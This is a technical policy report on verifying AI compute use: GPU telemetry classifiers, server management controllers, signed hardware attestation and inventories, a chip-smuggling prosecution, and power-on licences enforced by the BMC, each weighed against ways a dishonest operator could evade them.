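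For utilisation, the file specifies a group of measurements that NVIDIA calls GPM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists GPU and memory utilisation among them and notes that GPM is available on Hopper and later GPUs. The remaining four signals are less certain. The file has entries for clock settings and the PCIe connection, but it is unclear whether these give current clock speeds and traffic.

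A BMC can therefore probably obtain at least five of the nine signals on this hardware. The file also lists two useful readings that were not among the nine: the energy a GPU has used, which Summit's controllers did not provide, and the traffic over each of the GPU's 18 NVLink connections. NVLink traffic could be particularly helpful for detecting training that is spread across GPUs.

The BMC and NVML may measure different things under similar names. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a reference page for a telemetry tool, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time that at least one program was running on the GPU, so a small program can produce a reading of 100% while leaving most of the chip unused. If the BMC's figure instead reflects how much of the chip is busy, a classifier trained on the NVML figure could give wrong results.

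The refresh rate is also unknown. Google's file gives no intervals, but it marks temperature, power and energy as priority readings, and not utilisation, memory use or NVLink traffic. The controller may therefore update the last three less often. If it updated them only every ten seconds, a 30-second window would contain three values of each instead of 30, too few to show most repeating patterns. Rahman and Tajdari left the minimum workable sampling rate for future research.

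A BMC would have one advantage over NVML because it can also measure the power of the whole server. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. Some of the disguises made the CPU work hard, which the GPU readings did not show. During these runs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W for ordinary AI and scientific workloads. A BMC could look for this difference by comparing GPU power with server power, though the difference would be less obvious in a large server whose fans and CPUs already draw far more.

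Researchers could test the BMC directly by running the same workloads on an eight-GPU server and collecting readings through both NVML and the BMC. They could then retrain the classifier on the BMC readings and compare the error rates. Rahman and Tajdari have released their workload code, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The 98.2% figure shows what is possible with NVML, and the accuracy with BMC readings is still unknown.

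### Forged and replayed readings

Even a perfect classifier depends on readings that reflect what the GPUs are doing. An operator could forge readings that look like inference while the GPUs are training, or record the readings from a permitted job and replay them later. A replay may be harder to recognise because its figures came from a real GPU and are consistent with each other. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier does not help against an operator who can forge or replay readings.

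Moving the collection to the BMC would make forgery harder for a tenant, but not for an operator who can replace the controller's firmware. With signed reports, the verifier could prevent the operator from reusing an old report by sending a fresh random number each time and requiring the agent to include it. But the operator could still put old readings into a new report before the agent signs it. The signature would still be valid, because it verifies only which key signed the report, not whether the readings came from the GPU a moment earlier. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results against a dishonest operator conditional on hardware that protects the readings, the connection to the verifier and the monitoring software.

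Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for evidence that would be useful even if neither the host nor the GPU could be trusted. They gave the GPU a puzzle with a fresh random input and measured how long it took to return a solution. A GPU busy with other work should take longer.

Three of their puzzles tested the GPU's processing capacity in different ways. One required searching through many possible answers, another required a long sequence of calculations in a fixed order, and the third required multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI models. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

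A fourth test measured memory use. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and then, at unpredictable times, requested a calculation that used it. If the data had been moved to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did not fit on the GPU alongside the data, so running it caused a detectable delay.

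These tests would burden honest users. The first three used extra power and slowed the language models. The memory test had little effect on speed or power, but it occupied 60 GB that other work could not use. That would hardly be acceptable on GPUs that customers were paying for, though it might be on GPUs that an operator had declared idle.

The tests also measure how busy or full a GPU is, but do not identify the work it is doing. The competing language models were running inference. Monfared and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates. In their experiments, a program on the host sent the puzzles to the GPU. They did not try sending the puzzles from a BMC, which would need its own way to start a calculation on the GPU.

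### Measuring the current from outside the server's software

An external probe does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The operator can change what the GPU does, but cannot falsify the sensor's readings without tampering with the sensor or its connection.

The researchers recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces at ten million samples per second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle GPU. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

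Such a high sampling rate was unnecessary. Almost all the useful information was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% at roughly 38,000 samples per second. But even that rate is far higher than the one reading per second that BMCs supplied on Summit, so the probe's results cannot show what a BMC would detect from power readings alone.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of disguised training. When the classifier had not seen the disguise before, it still detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, and adding a rule to detect the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers set the rule so that it caused no additional false alarms in their ordinary recordings, but it caused some in recordings they had not used to set it.

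In their comparison with telemetry, Gargiulo and Kulp overstate its performance on unseen disguises. They cite 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average, but the original paper gives 92.2% for that test and 98.2% for the pooled data. The two studies used different disguises and hardware, so even the correct figures do not show which method is better.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach with the same type of GPU and probe. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and the verifier checks that it does nothing else. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of the permitted activities, which were idling, prefill and decode. The detector examined overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not resemble those recordings.

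During a day of testing, the detector found all 188 periods of hidden training that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm and the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. Kimpson put the upper limit for the decode phase at about 6.3 false alarms per GPU per hour.

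An alarm from this system means the GPU did something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a breach. The approach suits a GPU with a few predictable jobs better than a cloud server whose customers can run anything.

Detection also depends on honest reference recordings. If a permitted activity was missing from them, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which would at least alert the verifier to the problem. If training was present in them, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known examples of training. The recordings would also need to cover several days, because a detector using a short reference from one day flagged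 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Kimpson's tests also show that a classifier's error rate measured on one laboratory's workloads may not apply to another's, even on the same type of GPU. He tested two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. The one trained with disguised examples labelled all the permitted prefill as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of it, but completely missed one run of disguised training. Part of the difference from the earlier results may be due to model size, since his model had 168 million parameters and theirs had 4 to 21 billion.

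The main drawback of a probe is the access it requires. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, and to have to protect the probe from tampering. A BMC agent would need none of this extra equipment. Both probe studies used a GPU with its own power cable, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs. The GPUs in an eight-GPU server sit on a shared board and might need a different sensor.

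A verifier could reduce the cost by collecting BMC readings from every server and installing probes on a small random sample. The probes could not directly confirm the BMC's power readings because they respond only to rapid changes in current, not to a steady level. But if a server's BMC readings indicated inference while its probe indicated training, the verifier would have reason to inspect that server and others run by the same operator.

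## Listing GPUs and firmware through Redfish and PLDM

A verifier can check only the GPUs it knows about. If an operator declares 4,000 GPUs and trains a model on another 1,000, readings from the declared GPUs will not reveal the training. BMCs already keep a hardware inventory for maintenance, which could help. But a verifier using it would have to trust whoever controls the BMC, unless the components can sign what they report.

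### How an eight-GPU server compiles its inventory

Cisco's UCS C880A M8, a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, has two management controllers. The main BMC manages the whole server, and a second one manages the HGX baseboard, the NVIDIA circuit board that carries the GPUs. In Cisco's examples, the main BMC's Redfish service lists both, so an outside program can find the GPU baseboard through a single network address.

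In a server that follows the PLDM standard, a controller compiles the inventory in four steps:

1. It finds the components on its internal connections and gives each one an MCTP address.
2. It requests a list of the PLDM message types that each component supports.
3. It requests identity data, such as the manufacturer, model, part number and serial number.
4. It requests the version of the firmware now running and of any update waiting for a restart.

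A manufacturer may use its own messages for some of these steps. In either case, the controller translates the replies into Redfish resources, which look the same to an outside program. The following record is a constructed example for one GPU, with an invented serial number and firmware version:

```json
{
  "@odata.id": "/redfish/v1/Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_3",
  "Id": "GPU_3",
  "ProcessorType": "GPU",
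  "Manufacturer": "NVIDIA",
  "Model": "B300",
  "SerialNumber": "EXAMPLE-0003",
  "FirmwareVersion": "1.2.3",
  "Status": { "State": "Enabled", "Health": "OK" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @odata.id | The record's address within the Redfish service |
| Id | The controller's name for this GPU, often based on its position |
| ProcessorType | The kind of processor, which distinguishes GPUs from the main processors |
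| Manufacturer and Model | The maker and product name |
| SerialNumber | The number a verifier would compare with a register of chips |
| FirmwareVersion | The version of the GPU's own firmware |
| Status | Whether the GPU is available and working normally |

A separate Redfish list covers firmware across the whole server. It has 70 entries in Cisco's example and 66 in NVIDIA's for the DGX B300, including the BMC's own firmware. An entry can also link to the part that runs the firmware, as in a record from NVIDIA's manual for its network switch controllers.

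A governance agent would need to watch for older firmware versions as well as unknown ones. The DGX B300 normally installs firmware only if it is newer than the existing version, but an administrator can override this with the ForceUpdate setting. An operator might use it to restore a version with a known security flaw, or one released before the agent existed. The verifier would have to set a minimum version for each component and check the firmware inventory regularly. Cisco suggests reading it every 10 to 60 minutes, which would be more than enough.

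Missing entries are harder to interpret because ordinary faults and design choices also cause them. Dell's controller deliberately leaves the GPU baseboard out of its inventory when the server is off, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the HGX H100. NVIDIA's release notes for the DGX H100 and H200 describe a rare fault, since corrected, that could hide the baseboard's controller from the main BMC after a restart. Cisco advises monitoring programs to treat missing or outdated data as "Unknown", not as "OK". A verifier should do the same and ask for a new reading before suspecting fraud.

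### What a serial number proves

The SerialNumber field in a Redfish record may contain text that the BMC generated or a value that the GPU returned over PLDM. An outside program cannot distinguish the two because the field looks the same in both cases. A verifier can, however, check a signed SPDM measurement without trusting the BMC.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
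| Text from the BMC | The controller's firmware produced this text | Anyone who controls that firmware |
| Unsigned value from the GPU | A component returned this value, provided the BMC relayed it unchanged | Anyone who controls the BMC's firmware or its connection to the GPU |
| Signed measurement that answers a fresh challenge | A device with a key certified by the manufacturer answered after the verifier sent the challenge, and reported this firmware | Someone who extracts the key or compromises the part of the device that makes the measurements |

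An unsigned value from the GPU is good enough for a cloud company checking what hardware its tenants use. But an operator under inspection could fake this value by altering the BMC's firmware, or by connecting an ordinary computer to the management network to imitate a BMC, which takes only a web server and stored Redfish records.

SPDM makes this kind of imitation much harder. Suppose a verifier wants to check one GPU through a BMC that supports the standard:

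1. The verifier generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and sends it to the BMC in a Redfish request that names the GPU.
2. The BMC and GPU agree on a protocol version and on the algorithms they will use.
3. The BMC obtains the GPU's certificate chain, a series of signed documents that connects the GPU's public key to the manufacturer's root certificate.
4. The BMC requests the GPU's measurements and includes the nonce in its last request.
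5. The GPU signs the exchange, including the nonce and the measurements, with its private key.
6. The BMC returns the signed exchange to the verifier with a link to the certificate.

The measurements are mostly cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the firmware or its configuration changes. DMTF's Redfish definition also allows them to include the firmware version, a security version number and the state of the debugging features. The debugging state is important because an operator might use those features to interfere with a device running genuine firmware.

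The verifier then checks four things. The certificate chain must lead to the real manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier should obtain independently of the operator. The signature must match the exchange, the nonce must be the one the verifier sent, and the measurements must match those of approved firmware. NVIDIA shares reference measurements in a standard format called CoRIM.

The BMC can also check the device's identity and publish the result in a field called VerificationStatus. This saves an honest operator some work, but a verifier who relied on it would again be trusting text from the BMC. Letting the BMC choose the nonce carries a similar risk. Under DMTF's definition, the BMC generates a nonce if the outside program does not supply one, and altered firmware could then return an old signed exchange without the verifier being able to tell. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation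 via Redfish* instructs the outside program to generate a new nonce for every request.

An administrator may be able to turn the process off, because DMTF defines a setting that, when false, forbids the BMC from using SPDM with a component and makes it reject requests for signed measurements. A verifier would therefore have to treat a refusal as a failed check, at least on hardware known to support SPDM.

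A valid signature does not prove that the GPU is in the server that returned the signature. A compromised BMC could forward the challenge to a GPU in another building or country and pass back a genuine answer. The verifier would learn that the GPU exists and which firmware it runs, but would need another way to check its location, such as an inspection or a limit on response time.

### Which components can sign their measurements

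Signed measurements through a BMC already work on some servers, but the published evidence is better for other components than for GPUs. HPE's documentation for its iLO controller gives a worked example for a storage controller, and NVIDIA's instructions use a network card. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 chip as supporting SPDM over MCTP. That document covers networking equipment, so the absence of GPUs from its list does not mean they lack support.

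NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to give signed measurements to software on the host since the Hopper generation, as part of a security feature called confidential computing. It is less clear which GPUs can do this through a BMC. A diagram in the *SPDM Guide*, an unofficial tutorial, shows a route in OpenBMC from the Redfish web server through an SPDM program to a GPU, but a particular server may not support it. A regulator could find out by sending a challenge through the BMC to each GPU in a few common server models.

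A verifier could still use the host route if it were the only one that worked. The signature protects the answer regardless of which computer relays it, so a tenant with full control of the host could block an answer but not forge one.

The same method could help a verifier check the BMC. A version number is weak evidence of what the controller runs, since an implant can misreport it, as iLOBleed did on HPE servers. Signature checks during installation can also fail, as researchers demonstrated on Supermicro boards. The DGX B300 has a separate root-of-trust chip for its BMC, and NVIDIA lists this type of chip among the parts that support SPDM. If that chip measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result, a verifier could confirm that the controller is running an approved version that includes the governance agent. The verifier would still have to trust the chip and the code that takes the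 measurement.

### A worked example with eight missing serial numbers

Suppose an operator declares 512 servers with eight GPUs each. The verifier receives the expected 4,096 entries, but they contain only 4,088 different serial numbers, which counting the entries would not reveal.

The same number of duplicates can have different causes. If eight serial numbers each appear twice, one server may have repeated another server's list while the other 511 reported their GPUs correctly. If one serial number appears nine times, a firmware fault may have given nine GPUs the same placeholder, such as a row of zeros.

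| Possible explanation | Likely pattern | What signed answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent: the collecting program read one BMC at two addresses and missed another server | One server's eight serial numbers appear twice | 4,096 different GPUs, once the address list is correct |
| Innocent: technicians moved a GPU baseboard to another server between two readings | One set of eight appears twice, with different reading times | 4,096 different GPUs, if the first server has a replacement baseboard |
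| Innocent: a fault replaced some serial numbers with a placeholder | The same text appears nine times | 4,096 different GPUs |
| Deceptive: the operator copied one server's list to hide an absent or empty server | One server's eight serial numbers appear twice | 4,088 different GPUs |
| Deceptive: altered firmware repeats serial numbers to hide missing GPUs in several servers | Repeated numbers are spread across the fleet | 4,088 different GPUs |

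The pattern narrows the possibilities, but an accidental address error and a deliberate copy can look the same. To tell them apart, the verifier could first ask the operator to correct any faulty addresses, then send every GPU a different nonce within the same short period. It would count the distinct device certificates among the valid answers instead of the serial numbers. A GPU that answered for two servers would use the same certificate both times, so it would be counted only once. The short period would prevent technicians from moving a baseboard between servers to make both pass.

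If 4,096 certificates appeared, all the GPUs would exist, and the verifier could treat the duplicate serial numbers as a records problem. If only 4,088 appeared, the other eight GPUs might be missing, or they might only be broken or switched off. An inspector could find out by opening the servers that had not produced distinct answers. An inspector who instead chose 50 of the 512 servers at random would have only about a 10% chance of including the one that was missing its GPUs.

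The duplicates in this example would also appear only if the operator cheated carelessly. A more careful operator would invent eight new serial numbers, giving 4,096 entries with no repeats. Comparing the list with a register of manufactured chips would expose the invented numbers. But an operator who had bought eight real GPUs and sent them elsewhere could keep reporting their true serial numbers. The list would then match the register, and only a signed answer or a physical inspection could show that something was wrong.

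### Servers that never connect

An inventory omits any server whose BMC the collecting program cannot reach, because each BMC reports only on its own machine. An operator could hide a server by leaving its management cable unplugged or attaching it to a separate network. The verifier would not notice a gap in the list, because it never expected an entry for that server. Signed measurements do not help either, since the verifier does not know where to send the challenge.

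To know how many GPUs to expect, the verifier would need a record from outside the data centre. If a register showed that the operator had bought 4,200 GPUs and the controllers reported only 4,096, the operator would have to explain the other 104. Some might be spares or awaiting installation. If a second-hand sale went unrecorded, those GPUs would be missing from the operator's total in the register, but the previous owner should then have fewer GPUs than the register listed.

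Electricity meters could provide another check. A server full of working GPUs uses a lot of power whether or not its BMC is connected, so consumption well above the total for the declared servers would need an explanation. The check would work better for hundreds of hidden servers than for one or two, for the same reason that the Summit switchboard meters could not reveal false readings from a few nodes. It would not detect servers in a building the verifier did not know about.

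### Dummy servers in a smuggling case

A recent US prosecution shows how an inspection that depends on labels can fail. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 Department of Justice press release, summarises an indictment over servers with restricted NVIDIA GPUs. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user, and that many then went to China in unmarked boxes.

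The defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouses where the real servers were supposed to be, to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. According to TechRadar's account of the indictment, the auditor was elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photographs and videos of the replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers.

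Some of the replicas reappeared ahead of a US Department of Commerce inspection that December. Prosecutors say one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

The manufacturer, Supermicro, is not a defendant. Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third man has not appeared in court. The allegations against both men remain unproven.

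An inventory of serial numbers alone would probably not have exposed the replicas. The people accused of preparing them had serial-number stickers to attach, so they could presumably have put plausible numbers in a false Redfish report too. Missing reports from the controllers would not have been suspicious either, because the servers were supposedly boxed in storage, where they would have had no power.

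A signed measurement would have been a much better test. An inspector could have chosen a few boxes, had the servers plugged in and sent a challenge to a component in each. A non-working replica could not have answered. The result would also have gone directly to the verifier, so photographs from the warehouse could not have replaced it. Someone could still have cheated by fitting the replicas with working controllers that forwarded each challenge to the real servers in China. But the Chinese buyers would have had to keep those servers reachable, and an inspector might have noticed the extra delay or opened the case and found the GPUs missing.

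*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court documents, describes false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. A rule could require buyers to connect every server within a fixed period after delivery, perhaps two months, and to get permission for any longer storage. Under such a rule, the seller or regulator could have compared the shipping records with the signed answers after the deadline and asked why so many servers had never come online.

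## Requiring a licence before a server can power on

Readings and inventories can only reveal a violation, but a governance agent on a BMC could stop one by making the server's power depend on a licence. The licence would be a signed permission from a regulator that expires unless the regulator renews it. Most of the controls needed for this already exist. The main weakness is that on some motherboards the host can run without the BMC.

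### The power controls a BMC already has

Redfish defines nine power and reset actions, and IPMI has a shorter list. Geissler (2020), in *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces*, sets out how OpenBMC should match most of them:

| Redfish action | IPMI equivalent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| On, ForceOn | Power up | Turns the server on |
| GracefulShutdown | Soft off | Asks the operating system to shut down, then turns the server off |
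| ForceOff | Power down | Turns the server off at once, without warning the operating system |
| GracefulRestart | None | Warns the operating system and restarts it, with the power still on |
| ForceRestart | Hard reset | Restarts the host without warning, with the power still on |
| PowerCycle | Power cycle | Turns the server off and on again |
| PushPowerButton | None | Imitates a press of the physical power button |

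The remaining action, Nmi, interrupts the host so engineers can diagnose a fault. Support varies a little. For example, Lenovo's *POST* reference page lists every action except PushPowerButton.

In Geissler's design, Redfish's On and ForceOn and IPMI's power-up command all trigger the same internal command. That internal command would be a good place for a licence check, because a check in the Redfish web service would miss requests that arrived over IPMI. *Chassis Management Responsibility Allocation*, a design document from the server manufacturer Oxide, likewise recommends that only one part of the system carry out control actions, though requests for them may come from many places.

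A server can also start without a network request. Intel's IPMI specification lists other causes of a start or restart, including the front-panel buttons, an alarm from the server's clock and the return of mains power after an outage. A setting called the power restore policy determines whether the server stays off after an outage, returns to its previous state or always turns on. An agent would need the server to stay off until it had checked the licence, but host software can change this setting. Microsoft's *IpmiPowerRestorePolicy* describes a component of the host's boot firmware that compares the BMC's policy with the platform's preferred one and overwrites the BMC's policy if they differ. An agent would therefore have to control the power signal itself, not just the setting.

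The electrical signals used by OpenBMC's power-control program for Intel-based servers include POWER_BUTTON, which indicates to the controller that someone has pressed the power button. POWER_OUT carries the controller's own power signal to the motherboard, and PS_PWROK indicates that the power supply is stable. A licence check would withhold the POWER_OUT signal, which keeps the server off only if nothing else can produce that signal.

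### Whether a server can start without its BMC

On some boards, the host can run without a working controller. Intel's guide to its S1200V3RPS server board recommends disabling the BMC while debugging firmware, so that the controller's timers do not reset the system. A technician does this by moving a jumper, a small removable connector on the board. Supermicro's manual for the older H8QG6-F also describes a jumper that turns off the BMC. Asus provides one on a workstation board, but warns that disabling the controller can cause errors in fan control and hardware monitoring.

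The physical power button may also work when the controller has crashed. OpenBMC's program relies on hardware passthrough, a feature of ASPEED's AST2500 chip that connects the button to the power output without waiting for software. The developers changed the controller's start-up code to keep this feature enabled. On such a board, pressing the button would presumably start the server even while the controller's main firmware was loading or had frozen, and the agent could not prevent it.

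A later change to OpenBMC added a software alternative, in which the firmware sets the output pin itself to imitate a button press. An agent could then refuse the request to power on, but the button would not work for technicians if the controller froze.

IPMI has no standard way to block the power button either. Its command for disabling front-panel buttons can stop them from resetting the server or turning it off, but not from turning it on. Manufacturers could add this function to their own firmware, and some may have done so.

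| Condition of the BMC | Can the host start? |
|---|---|
| Disabled with a jumper | Yes, on at least some older server and workstation boards |
| Frozen, and someone presses the button | Probably, on boards that use hardware passthrough |
| Working, and someone presses the button | Yes, unless the firmware handles the button and refuses |
| Physically removed | Not established |

None of these documents covers a current eight-GPU server, which may depend more heavily on its controller, partly for cooling. In Oxide's design, the management processor alone controls the fans and must shut down the main power if it cannot keep the components below their maximum temperatures. An operator who disabled the BMC of a hot GPU server might need another way to run its fans.

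A regulator could test each common server model by disabling the BMC, pressing the power button and checking whether the GPUs can run a program. If they can, the manufacturer might be able to reprogram the chip that sequences the server's power so that it waits for a signal from the BMC. Without that change, operators could bypass a power-on licence by disabling the BMC.

### How the licence check would work

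Suppose an administrator asks a licensed server to turn on. The check could proceed as follows:

1. The agent keeps the host off and generates a random nonce.
2. It prepares a request containing the nonce, the server's identity and the identities of its GPUs, and signs the request with a private key unique to that controller.
3. The operator's management program forwards the request to the regulator, so the BMC does not need its own internet connection.
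4. The regulator's licensing service checks the signature and looks up the server in its register. If the operator has permission, the service signs a licence that repeats the identities and nonce and states when it expires.
5. The agent checks the regulator's signature using a public key stored in its firmware. It also checks that the identities and nonce match its request.
6. If everything matches, the agent lets the host start. If anything is wrong or missing, the host stays off.
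7. While the host runs, the agent checks every hour that the licence is still valid, and requests a new one before it expires.

Leaving out any part of this procedure would give the operator a way around it:

| Missing part | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Server identity | Use one licence on every server |
| Fresh nonce | Reuse an old licence |
| Regulator's signature | Write its own licences |
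| Expiry date | Keep using the server after the regulator withdraws permission |
| Trusted clock or counter | Turn back the clock so that the licence never expires |
| Refusal by default | Block all messages from the regulator and carry on |

The BMC's clock is hard to trust because an administrator can usually set it or choose the time server it consults. A counter would be safer. The agent could count seconds from when it generated the nonce and treat the licence as valid for, say, seven days, without needing to know the date. If the controller lost power, the agent would lose the count and request a new licence.

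A grace period, during which the server keeps running after its licence expires, makes this harder. If unplugging the server reset the grace period, an operator could unplug it once a day and keep using it indefinitely without a new licence. To prevent this, the agent would have to either store the amount of grace period used in memory that nobody could restore to an earlier state, or allow no grace period after a restart.

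IPMI already has a watchdog timer that can cut a server's power. Host software starts the timer and must keep resetting it to show that the operating system is still working. If the resets stop, the BMC can restart the server or turn it off. But this timer would be a poor basis for a licence, because its longest countdown is about 109 minutes, host software can stop it with a command, and restarting the BMC also stops it. A licensing agent would need its own timer that neither host software nor the operator's administrators can control.

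The regulator could also attach conditions to renewal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware on AI chips could require periodic authorisation, which the operator would receive only after auditors had seen evidence of compliance. If the BMC enforced the licence instead, the evidence could include power readings and signed GPU inventories. A suspicious reading would then lead to questions before the next renewal instead of an automatic shutdown.

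### Licences inside the chip

Offline licensing puts the check in the AI chip instead. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time the chip's operations. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs and stops when none remain.

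His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles per second. Turning off the chip forfeits the rest of the allowance, because saving it would require memory that the chip can update but an attacker cannot.

Petrie's main design uses numbered licences instead of a nonce. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any it has used before. It could record the number in eFuses, which the chip can burn but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in these fuses, so each licence would have to last longer. An operator can also stockpile numbered licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after receiving signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones. He also offers a version in which the chip generates random data at start-up and waits for the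 regulator to sign it, much like the BMC procedure above.

| | Licence in the BMC | Petrie's licence in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Power to the whole server | Computation on one chip |
| What it measures | Elapsed time | Clock cycles |
| Effect of moving the GPU to an unlicensed server | The GPU escapes the check | None, because the check moves with the GPU |
| How to bypass it | Disabling the controller may be enough | Requires unauthorised firmware, a flaw in the mechanism or a physical attack on the chip |
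| Whose help it needs | The maker of the server or its BMC firmware | The chip's manufacturer |

A licence check is harder to defeat on the chip than on the BMC, which has one check on one power signal. Ansari describes an even more resistant design for future chips, also by Petrie, in which up to 10,000 small security blocks each verify the licence and control part of the chip's logic. An attacker would have to defeat blocks throughout the chip. Together, the blocks would occupy less than 1% of the area of an H100.

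However, the chip version is not ready. In 2024, Petrie estimated that developers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Based on NVIDIA's public description, he thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as R&D.

Hardware makers already use licensing. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who buy a licence, and server manufacturers sell licences for management features. A BMC scheme could help regulators prepare for licensing built into chips. Petrie expects the legal framework and approval process for his firmware design to carry over to more secure hardware, and much of a BMC scheme's register and signing service could too.

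### How much computing an expired licence would allow

Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and the regulator stops renewing their licences. The agents check licences once an hour and allow a 24-hour grace period. If a licence expires just after a check, the agent takes almost an hour to detect it, and the server then runs for another 24 hours. The 8,000 GPUs could therefore provide up to 200,000 GPU-hours after expiry.

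For comparison, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The table's figures are based on each GPU performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is a plausible rate for an H100 during training, though newer GPUs would do more.

| Policy | Maximum use after expiry | Share of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
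| Hourly check, no grace period | 8,000 GPU-hours | 0.1% |
| Hourly check, 24-hour grace period | 200,000 GPU-hours | 3% |
| Hourly check, seven-day grace period | 1,352,000 GPU-hours | 19% |
| Check only at power-on | No fixed limit; 5,760,000 GPU-hours in 30 days | 83% in 30 days |

A one-day grace period would not give this operator time to train a model of that size from scratch, but it might be enough to finish one that was nearly complete. If the agent checked licences only at power-on, the operator could keep training until the servers restarted. Even a restart might not trigger the check, because GracefulRestart and ForceRestart leave the power on. The agent would also have to cover those actions and restarts that begin in the operating system, which may never reach the BMC as a request.

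Refusing only restarts would still have some effect, because faults and maintenance force servers to restart. If the average server needed a restart every 100 days, about ten of the 1,000 would drop out on the first day, and roughly a quarter would be off after a month. The operator could keep training on the rest, but more slowly. This might put enough pressure on a company in a dispute with its regulator, but it would not stop a state that needed only a few more weeks of training.

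### What a mistaken shutdown would cost

Frequent checks limit unauthorised use, but each one could fail by mistake. Suppose one check in 100,000 wrongly fails, perhaps because of a storage fault or firmware bug, and the agent responds by cutting power. The 1,000 servers make 1,000 checks an hour, so one server would lose power by mistake about every 100 hours, or about seven times in a 30-day month.

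For 1,000 separate jobs, this would be a minor nuisance. But a synchronised training run needs all 8,000 GPUs at every step, so losing one server stops the whole run. The operator then has to replace or restart the server and resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. With hourly checkpoints, the run loses half an hour of work on average, and restarting might take another half hour.

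Each mistake would therefore waste about 8,000 GPU-hours, although only eight GPUs would lose power. That is 1% of the cluster's capacity over 100 hours. A run on ten times as many servers would stop every ten hours and lose about 10% of its time.

A grace period would prevent nearly all of these shutdowns. If the agent cut power only after two failed checks in a row, and failures were independent, the whole cluster would have fewer than one mistaken shutdown per thousand years. But real failures would often have a common cause. If the regulator's licensing service went down, every server could fail to renew its licence at once. With a 24-hour grace period, a two-day outage could shut down the whole cluster. The grace period should therefore be longer than any likely outage, which conflicts with the aim of limiting use after expiry.

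The agent could reduce the damage by warning the operator well before the deadline, so that the training program could save its work. The agent could then use GracefulShutdown, followed by ForceOff if the operating system did not respond. It could also lower the server's power limit instead of turning the server off. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar option for chips, which could run at reduced capacity when their licence expired. But in a synchronised run, one server slowed by mistake would still delay all the others.

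### Removing the controller

An operator who wants to avoid the licence may find it easier to attack the hardware than the cryptography. They could move a jumper, replace the controller or supply the power signal from another device. They could also take over the BMC's firmware through a software flaw, without opening the server.

Petrie argues that a licensing scheme should above all resist attacks that an operator could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A jumper that disables the controller would allow such an attack. If using it took ten minutes per server, one technician could finish all 1,000 servers in about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Physical attacks on the chips in Petrie's scheme might require expensive equipment, and he expects them to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

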